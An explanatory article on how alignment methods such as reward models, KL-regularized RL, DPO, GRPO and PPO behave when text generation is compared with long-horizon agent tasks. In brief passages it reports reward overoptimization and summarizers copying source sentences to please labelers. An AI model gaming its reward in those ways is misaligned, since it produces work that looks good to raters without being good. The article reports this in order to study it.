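# How reinforcement learning over long horizons differs from language model decoding as a setting for alignment methods

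## How a language model and a reinforcement learning agent choose their next action

Alignment methods aim to make an AI system behave as people want it to. Researchers refined many of the best-known ones on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decoding is the procedure that turns such a model's probabilities into text. Reinforcement learning, an older and wider field, studies how a system can learn from rewards to make a series of decisions, where each decision affects what comes next. Robot arms and game-playing programs fit this description. Language models do too, but text is an unusually easy case, and a method that works on text may depend on its being easy.

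### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. At step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state, and the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that measures how good the step was. The horizon $T$ is the number of decisions in one attempt.

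*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as a simple example of a reinforcement learning agent. The state is the temperature of the room, and the action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The thermostat influences how fast the room warms up but cannot set the rate, which depends on physics.

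A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Heater on below 70°F, otherwise off" is a policy. One full attempt produces a trajectory $\tau$, the whole sequence of states and actions, and its probability is a product:

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \cdot \underbrace{\pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, P(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)}_{\text{first step}} \cdot \underbrace{\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)}_{\text{second step}} \cdots$$

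and so on through all $T$ steps.

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution over starting states. Training can change the $\pi$ factors. The others belong to the environment.

The return of a trajectory is its total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards. A second value function, $Q_\pi(s, a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the policy might take, so the advantage, $Q - V$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

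"Markov" in the name refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, the next state does not depend on anything earlier. A state with this property is called a Markov state. If the heater took five minutes to start giving heat, temperature alone would not be a Markov state, because two rooms at 65°F could behave differently depending on when their heaters turned on.

### Text generation in the same terms

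Writing a reply fits this scheme closely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus every token so far, and the action as the next token, which the model picks from its vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3). The transition appends that token to the text. The attempt ends when the model emits a special end token or reaches a length limit. Reward is usually zero until the end, when the finished reply gets one score. Almost all training frameworks set $\gamma$ to 1, so the score counts the same however long the reply is.

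In language model decoding, the current text and the chosen token fully determine the next state. If the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model picks "Paris", the next state can only be "The capital of France is Paris". All the randomness comes from the model's sampling. The state is also trivially Markov, which follows from the choice to use the full text so far as the state.

| | Language model writing one reply | Household robot clearing a table |
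|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and all tokens so far | Camera image and joint positions, perhaps with some record of the past |
| Action | Next token | A movement of the arm or wheels |
| Transition | The token joins the text, with certainty | Physics, including slips and people walking in |
| Reward | Usually one score at the end | Often one score at the end, sometimes partial scores on the way |
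| End of attempt | End token or length limit | Task finished, failed or out of time |

Lambert describes the left-hand column more coarsely, treating the whole reply as one action, so that a prompt and its completion make up an entire attempt and there are no state transitions. Training has often mixed the two descriptions. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the usual pipeline learns its reward as if the reply were a single action and then optimises token by token, which they call a contradiction.

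### What changes for a robot or a web agent

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser, for example to book a train. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares single-reply training, item by item, with the training of agents like this one or the robot with its table. The two kinds of training differ on most items.

**Transitions can be random**, so the same action in the same situation can lead to different outcomes. A robot may grip a wet glass the same way twice and drop it once, or a web agent may click "confirm" and find that the last seat has gone. Conversations with more than one exchange also have random transitions. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) models the user's replies this way because the policy does not control those tokens. When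 transitions are random, a good outcome is weaker evidence about the decisions that preceded it, because some of it may be luck.

Feedback comes late in both settings, since a single reply is also scored only at the end. The settings differ in what happens between a decision and its score. In the tool-calling and coding tasks of *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent is rewarded only when the episode ends, after a series of actions and responses from the environment. Judging each step as it happens is also difficult. Lang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that asks the user for more detail instead of answering. Asking may be the better choice or a waste of the user's time, and a rater can hardly tell which without seeing how the conversation continues.

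A developer can sample a hundred drafts of an email and delete ninety-nine, but cannot undo sending one. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's outputs into text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and actions, which either fetch information or modify the environment. Only modifications can do damage that a restart will not undo, so a web search is closer to a draft than to a purchase. Whether a system can return to the same state also affects how people can compare its behaviour. Replies to the same prompt all share a starting point, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did not assume that they could reset their simulated robots to an arbitrary state, so their raters generally compared stretches of behaviour that began from different situations.

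The robot cannot see inside the cupboard, and the web agent cannot access the railway's database, so each observes only part of its environment's state. A partially observable MDP models this situation. The environment has a hidden state $s_t$, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses this model for language-model agents and lets the policy act on the full history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. When a language model generates a single reply, it observes the full state, because the state is defined as the text so far.

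A reinforcement learning agent may choose its next action without a record of its past ones. A robot's policy often takes only the current sensor readings as input, and Christiano and colleagues wrote theirs as a function from the latest observation to an action. Suppose a robot is cooking soup and has already added salt. The camera image looks the same with or without the salt, so unless the robot's state records that step, it may well salt the soup again. A language model that keeps its full transcript avoids this problem, but the transcript can outgrow the context window. Yang and colleagues list systems that replace past turns with a summary or erase intermediate reasoning once it is no longer needed. After this kind of context compaction, a language-model agent can also lack a record of what it has done.

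A task can have some of these five properties without the others. For example, a coding agent in a sandbox can restart from a saved copy as often as its developers like, but may still wait hours for its only reward. Which of the properties a task has matters more than whether its agent is a language model.

### Reward models and three ways of using them

For many tasks nobody can write the reward function down. A reward model is a learned substitute. People compare pairs of outputs, and a neural network $R$ learns to score them so that the scores predict the choices. For two outputs $A$ and $B$, the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

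$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that the higher-scoring output wins about 73% of the time.

One way to use such a score for alignment is best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ complete candidates from the model, scores each and keeps the one with the highest score. The model stays unchanged, but every use requires extra computation.

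Reward-guided decoding acts earlier, while the model is still generating text. It scores the unfinished text, often with an estimated value function, and uses the score to raise the probability of promising next tokens and lower that of the rest. This also leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely without guidance at run time. Some methods use reinforcement learning with a reward model. Others, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model.

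### KL divergence over many steps

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimized too strongly against it produces outputs that score well but read badly. The usual safeguard is to keep the policy near a reference policy, the model as it was before alignment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) does this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the optimal policy under this trade-off has a known closed form.

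The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the notation of Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference picks each of two actions half the time and the new policy picks one of them 80% of the time. The divergence is then $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5)$, or about 0.19 nats.

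For a long task the relevant distribution is the one over whole trajectories, which looks hopeless to compute, because it contains the environment's transition probabilities and nobody knows those. They turn out not to matter for the ratio. Write the trajectory probability from the formula above once for each policy and divide. Both policies start from the same distribution and act in the same environment, so $\rho_0$ and every $P$ appear above and below the line and cancel:

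$$\log \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Then average over the trajectories that the new policy produces. In any given state, averaging the log-ratio over actions gives exactly the KL divergence in that state, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

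This is the chain rule for KL divergence over steps. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives it for control problems, and Lang and colleagues prove it for conversations with a user whose replies are random. Tang and Munos state the version for tokens, where every transition has probability 1, so no transition probabilities need to cancel.

The identity lets a developer compute a long task's divergence by adding up quantities computed at each step. Ten decisions like the one in the example add up to about 1.9 nats. The identity requires both policies to face the same transition probabilities, so it does not apply when one policy runs in a simulator and the other in a real kitchen. The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, but they still affect the average because they help determine which states the policy reaches. Tang and Munos found that common training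 code overlooks a version of this effect even for text. An early token changes the contexts in which all later divergences arise, so a loss that treats each token separately captures at best part of the true gradient.

### From simulated robots to text and back to long tasks

Learning from preferences began with reinforcement learning agents, before it was applied to language models. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two independent papers from 2011, but Christiano and colleagues brought it to modern neural networks in 2017. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and said which they preferred. The reward model gave each step its own reward and added these up over the clip. The agents learned most of the tasks from between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which it is hard to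 write a reward function by hand, from about an hour of feedback.

Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labelers now picked the best of four continuations of the same passage, and the reward model gave each whole continuation a single score. For the style tasks, each continuation was 24 tokens long, and people preferred the model fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the original 86% of the time. Summarization took 60,000 comparisons, but the models learned to copy whole sentences from the source, perhaps because labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

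Most later systems, including ChatGPT, kept the single score for a whole response. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) stresses that the optimisation methods came from control theory, where success has a clear definition, and were carried over largely unchanged to a domain where it often has none.

Researchers are again training agents on long tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes agents that serve simulated retail customers, calling tools along the way and receiving a reward late in the task. In a preliminary run, the average validation reward rose from 0.25 to 0.44. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained travel-planning agents and found that an unstable environment can make the policy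 worse. This hazard has no counterpart in language model decoding, where the only transition is to append a token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) addresses credit assignment, the problem of working out which decisions in a trajectory caused its result. Unlike the robots of 2017, which learned from scratch, these agents start from a pretrained language model, so the habits and tools developed for text models carry over.

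### Four views and five questions

Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning methods need to change for language models. Some treat a whole response as a single action, which would make methods for sequential decisions mostly unnecessary. Others treat each token as an action with its own value, which would make language models ordinary reinforcement learning agents already. A third group thinks the main difference arises when an environment starts to respond. A fourth argues that a compact state should replace the full history.

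In practice the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Did an attempt succeed because of good decisions or because of luck?
- Can an agent repeat attempts and discard the bad ones, as best-of-n sampling requires?
- Can one reward at the end train many decisions?
- What must a policy remember of its own past actions?
- Does staying close to a reference model still limit harm over many steps?

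## The view that a whole response is a single action

On one widely held view, aligning a language model that writes single replies is a contextual bandit problem, which is a decision problem with only one step. The learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward, and its choice does not affect the next context. For a language model, the prompt is the context, the whole response is the action, and the score of the finished text is the reward.

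### One prompt, one choice, one score

The argument starts from the fact that transitions in text generation are deterministic, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Choosing tokens one by one is therefore equivalent to choosing a whole response from a very large set of possible responses. The model receives no reward until the response is complete, and the response does not affect the next prompt because, as Lambert points out, prompts come from a dataset.

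The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm makes the equivalence concrete. REINFORCE samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward:

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t R(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Treating the whole response as one action gives the same update as treating every token as an action and crediting each with the full reward. The two descriptions lead to different training only if the method adds a quantity that varies from token to token, such as an estimate of how well an unfinished response is going.

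Researchers described a whole output as a single action before large language models existed. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) traces this description to machine translation systems that learned from users' feedback, where each translated sentence counted as one action. Cai sees no major algorithmic difference between that work and today's preference training.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

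If a response is a single action, the best policy has an exact formula. The goal is to maximize expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Both terms are averages over responses drawn from $\pi$, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

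The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, but it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

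Suppose the reference model gives a curt answer 90% of the time and a helpful one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the helpful answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and after normalizing, the optimal policy gives that answer 45% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share is 86%. A response that the reference model never gives has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

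The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{510}$ responses of 100 tokens.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid computing $Z(x)$. They solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

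In the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Take a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big)$$

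Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio $\log\,[\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. The only quantities left in the formula are probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and fits the predicted preferences to the human ones by minimizing the negative logarithm of this probability over a dataset of comparisons. It draws no samples during training.

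We can check this with the curt and helpful answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy raised the helpful answer from 10% to about 45% and lowered the curt one from 90% to about 55%. The difference between the two log-ratios is 2, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 1, which was the gap in reward between the two answers.

DPO cannot recover the absolute level of the reward for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this does not matter, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. This amount cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but the cancellation can fail once a task runs over many turns.

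Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, and without this weighting the model could degenerate. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, on controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue.

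Cai rewrites the DPO update as REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for the preferred response and −1 for the other, multiplied by the weight DPO gives the pair. An important difference is that REINFORCE samples its responses from the current policy, while DPO takes them from a fixed dataset.

### Do values for unfinished text help?

Researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimization) for robots and games before applying it to language models. It treats each token as an action and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of every unfinished response. If a whole response is one action, the critic is unnecessary. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the critic is needed, using models of about 7 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and a dialogue dataset from Anthropic.

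They compared PPO with REINFORCE and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which draws several responses to each prompt and measures each one's reward against the average of the others. They also ran "vanilla policy gradient", which keeps the token as the action and learns a baseline for each unfinished text. GPT-4 judged how often each model's output beat a reference text:

| Method | Action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
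|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples | Whole response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | Whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | Whole response, fixed data | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

In the closest comparison, REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as a single action, beats vanilla policy gradient by 0.3 to 3 points. This supports the claim that token-level modelling is unnecessary, but gives little support to the claim that it is harmful. PPO's 32% with Llama seems to come from a run that went wrong by producing very short replies, which averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 61 for RLOO.

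Ahmadian and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, a PPO setting that determines how much the algorithm relies on the critic's estimates instead of the final score. The less PPO relied on the critic, the higher the reward. They argue that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so a critic has little random variation to smooth out, and its errors outweigh this benefit. They add that relying on the critic would be worthwhile in a highly random environment, which limits how far the result applies beyond text.

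Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, went further and removed almost everything. Their baseline draws one response per question, uses the raw reward (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) and processes 32 questions at a time. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters this way. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the share of test problems solved at the first attempt rose from about zero to between 45% and 60%. On the harder MATH dataset, the same models gained 5, 18 and 0 percentage points.

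Replacing the raw reward with the advantage used by GRPO, a popular algorithm described below, added between 0 and 10 points. Using 64 responses per question instead of one added between 4 and 17. Each refinement made almost no difference for at least one combination of model and dataset, and Xie and colleagues think researchers should find out why before inventing more refinements.

### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

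Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. It has no critic. For each question it samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them, and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose two of five answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Every token in a response receives the same advantage. GRPO then computes a quantity $S_i$ for each response by averaging over its tokens:

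$$S_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\Big\}$$

Training maximizes the expected average of $S_i$ over the group. Here $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that produced the sample. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1.

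Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this amounts to a form of supervised fine-tuning. They identify two assumptions in the way DeepSeek and others describe the task:

- A state is nothing more than the actions so far, joined together.
- The reward comes only at the end, and the algorithm spreads it evenly over all tokens.

Together, they argue, these reduce the Markov decision process to a contextual bandit, in which generating tokens only builds the arm. Their comparison is with filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, in which a model answers questions, a checker marks the answers, and the model trains to imitate its own correct ones before the cycle repeats. The reduction from GRPO takes five steps:

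1. Drop the KL term. Samineni and colleagues cite earlier findings that it has little effect, since clipping already limits how far the policy moves in an update.
2. Assume that every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ stays within the clipping range, so that the minimum and the clip disappear.
3. Move the advantage outside the sum over tokens, which is possible because it is the same for all of them.
4. Use a reward that is either 0 or 1. All correct answers to a question then share one advantage, $\hat{A}^+$, and all wrong answers share another, $\hat{A}^-$.
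5. Take the gradient.

The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{correct}}\frac{\hat{A}^+}{|o_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}) + \sum_{i \in \text{wrong}}\frac{\hat{A}^-}{|o_i|}\sum_t \rho_{i,t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t})\right)\right]$$

Training makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and, since $\hat{A}^-$ is negative, those of wrong answers less likely. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also makes the tokens of correct answers more likely, but it ignores wrong answers.

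When a whole response is treated as a single action, GRPO still differs from filtered fine-tuning in one way. Its weights depend on how hard the question is, so correct answers get more weight when the model usually fails and wrong answers get more weight when it usually succeeds. Filtered fine-tuning weights correct and wrong answers equally.

The algebra relies on even credit and on rewards of 0 or 1. It would also hold for an agent whose environment responded at random, because the objective does not include the environment's probabilities. The assumption about states supports the further claim that even credit loses nothing important.

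Samineni and colleagues then compared the methods on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each method sampled five responses per question. These are the percentages of test problems solved by two sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba:

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
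| Before training | 0.07 | 0.05 | 22.67 | 0.09 |
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| GRPO without KL | 55.19 | 42.43 | 76.87 | 70.82 |
| Filtered, correct answers only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, wrong answers only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

The methods get similar scores on GSM8K, even with larger models. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO, 91.8% with PPO and 91.5% with filtered fine-tuning on both kinds of answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model reached 82.4%, 81.9% and 83.7% respectively. That model scored 0.07% before training, which is implausibly low as a measure of its arithmetic. Some of the improvement in these experiments probably comes from learning to write the answer in the form the checker expects, which almost any method can teach.

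"Comparable" is a fair description of the GSM8K results but overstates the similarity on the other tests. On Countdown, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat the two-sided filtered version by 5.5 points and the version trained only on correct answers by almost 18. Training only on wrong answers failed completely. The results also diverged when Samineni and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. GRPO scored 34.0% and two-sided filtered training 49.4%, compared with 40.8% for the untrained model.

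The strength of the equivalence argument also depends on what counts as supervised learning. The two-sided method samples from the current model, lowers the probability of failures, and in practice keeps the probability ratios and the clipping, which makes it close to REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO does not identify which tokens mattered, and that most of the improvement comes from trying responses and filtering them by outcome. Their experiments are good evidence for both conclusions, but weaker evidence that GRPO should not be called reinforcement learning.

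### Why wrong answers grow longer

DeepSeek reported that R1's responses grew longer during training and attributed this to the model learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues instead attribute it to the factor $1/|o_i|$, which divides a response's advantage by its length in tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.82, a 100-token answer receives a penalty of 0.0082 per token, while a 1,000-token answer receives a tenth of that. Training therefore favors longer answers when the model is wrong and shorter ones when it is right, since a short correct answer gets more reward per token.

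They measured answer lengths on Countdown while training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Under GRPO and two-sided filtered training, wrong answers first became shorter, then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. When the model trained on correct answers alone, wrong answers did not grow like this. This helps rule out the alternative explanation that wrong answers grew because the problems still unsolved late in training are harder and need more working.

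The experiment covers one small model and one number game, so it does not show that longer reasoning is useless in R1. The bias comes from GRPO's division by response length, not from treating a response as a single action. The REINFORCE update at the start of this section adds up the token terms without dividing by length, and a later variant of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, removes the division.

### Does a horizon mean anything here?

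In 2020, after OpenAI had used human preferences to train models to summarize, people discussed online whether such a task has a horizon at all. A critic of the method doubted that the task needed reinforcement learning, arguing that plain next-token training already produced good text and that many errors were confined to a single token. If a model wrote "Paris, the capital of Canada", a person could mark "Canada" as the mistake instead of giving the whole passage a low score, which wouldn't show where the mistake was.

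Another participant suggested that the critic's proposal was OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. The critic disagreed, saying that OpenAI's set-up had no horizon as such, only episodes of fixed length with a reward at the end. The other participant then defined the horizon as the number of steps over which the algorithm must assign credit. By that definition, the horizon was the length of the text in OpenAI's method and 1 in the critic's proposal.

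The critic answered that a horizon is a meaningful setting only when there are rewards along the way. With a single final reward, a horizon $n$ steps shorter than the text sets the value of the first $n$ steps to zero. A horizon of 1 would leave the model unchanged until the last token, which would get all the credit. The other participant agreed.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about the word "horizon". When only the finished text receives a score, there is no useful choice of horizon to make, but the text still has a length, and one score has to train all of its tokens. Whether length makes learning harder is a separate question that has to be answered by experiment.

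### Why online training still beats DPO

If a response is one action, a reward function and its optimal policy carry the same information, and the DPO derivation converts one into the other. Learning a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it should therefore have no advantage over training the policy directly on human comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods reach the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions and optimization is perfect. Sampling from the model also adds no information about human preferences, because no human judges the new samples.

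In practice, training a reward model first works better than training directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss and settings throughout so that only the data differed. The offline version trained on human comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on those same human comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new training pair. GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people.

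A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports that, with 1.4 billion parameters, offline DPO reached a win rate of 49.7%, or 52.2% with twice the training. Online DPO reached 56.1% from the same starting point, and 59.3% when it started from the finished offline model. At 2.8 billion parameters, the figures were 54.9% offline and 60.8% online. Similarly, RLOO beat DPO in all three of Ahmadian and colleagues' comparisons. RLOO also treats the response as a single action, so these results are stronger evidence against training on fixed data than against the bandit description.

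Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, recognizing a good route takes only a check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must know which way to turn in every cell. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a reward model can learn the judgement from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO must learn the harder function directly.

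Several results fit this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Reward models that scored the whole text also predicted human choices on held-out comparisons better than models that had to compute the score from token probabilities, as DPO does. Other explanations fit the results less well. If extra samples merely made optimization easier, nearly tripling the data by adding prompts should have helped, but it made little difference.

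The most direct tests tried to remove the gap in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. In one test, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so that producing one was hardly more complex than judging it. Offline DPO scored 21.9%, and a further round of online training scored 23.2%. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. Judging by that standard requires knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training again brought no gain, with the score going from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second round of offline training raised it to 0.358.

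These experiments used small models and one kind of task, and shortening a summary to two words changes more than the difficulty of writing it. If the account is right, the online advantage should also vanish with enough human data. Swamy and colleagues saw a steady lead of 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data, and they infer that their dataset is still far too small for the effect to appear. They may be right, but the prediction remains untested.

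If the explanation holds, a response can be treated as a single action when scoring it, but not when generating it. In a true one-step problem, applying the exponential formula once converts a reward into the best policy. For a text of many tokens, the model needs the probability of each next token, which depends on the rewards of all the ways the text might continue. Swamy and colleagues therefore describe what DPO learns as a Q-function rather than a reward, and they expect online training to have a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations and agentic tasks.

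## The view that each token is an action with its own value

To choose its next token well, a language model needs an estimate of how good the text will turn out to be if it picks a given token. Such an estimate is a Q-function, and reinforcement learning has decades of methods for learning Q-functions and acting on them. On the token-level view, decoding is therefore an easy case of reinforcement learning, and methods from control and game playing should carry over once someone has a good value function.

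The best argument for this view is the mathematical result that choosing tokens one at a time, guided by the correct value of each, produces exactly the optimum defined by treating the whole response as a single action.

### The regularized Bellman recursion

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. The goal is again to maximize expected reward with a KL penalty, which the chain rule splits into one term per token.

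Start with a text that needs only one more token. This is a one-step problem, so the exponential formula solves it, and the best achievable score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the normalizing sum. Call that score $V(s)$. Now go back one token. Choosing token $a$ in state $s$ earns $r(s,a)$ and leads with certainty to the longer text $s'$, from which the best achievable score is $V(s')$. The choice is again a one-step problem, with $r(s,a) + V(s')$ as its reward. Repeating this all the way back to the prompt gives

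$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a) &= r(s,a) + V(s') \\ V(s) &= \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta} \\ \pi^*(a \mid s) &= \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta} \end{aligned}$$

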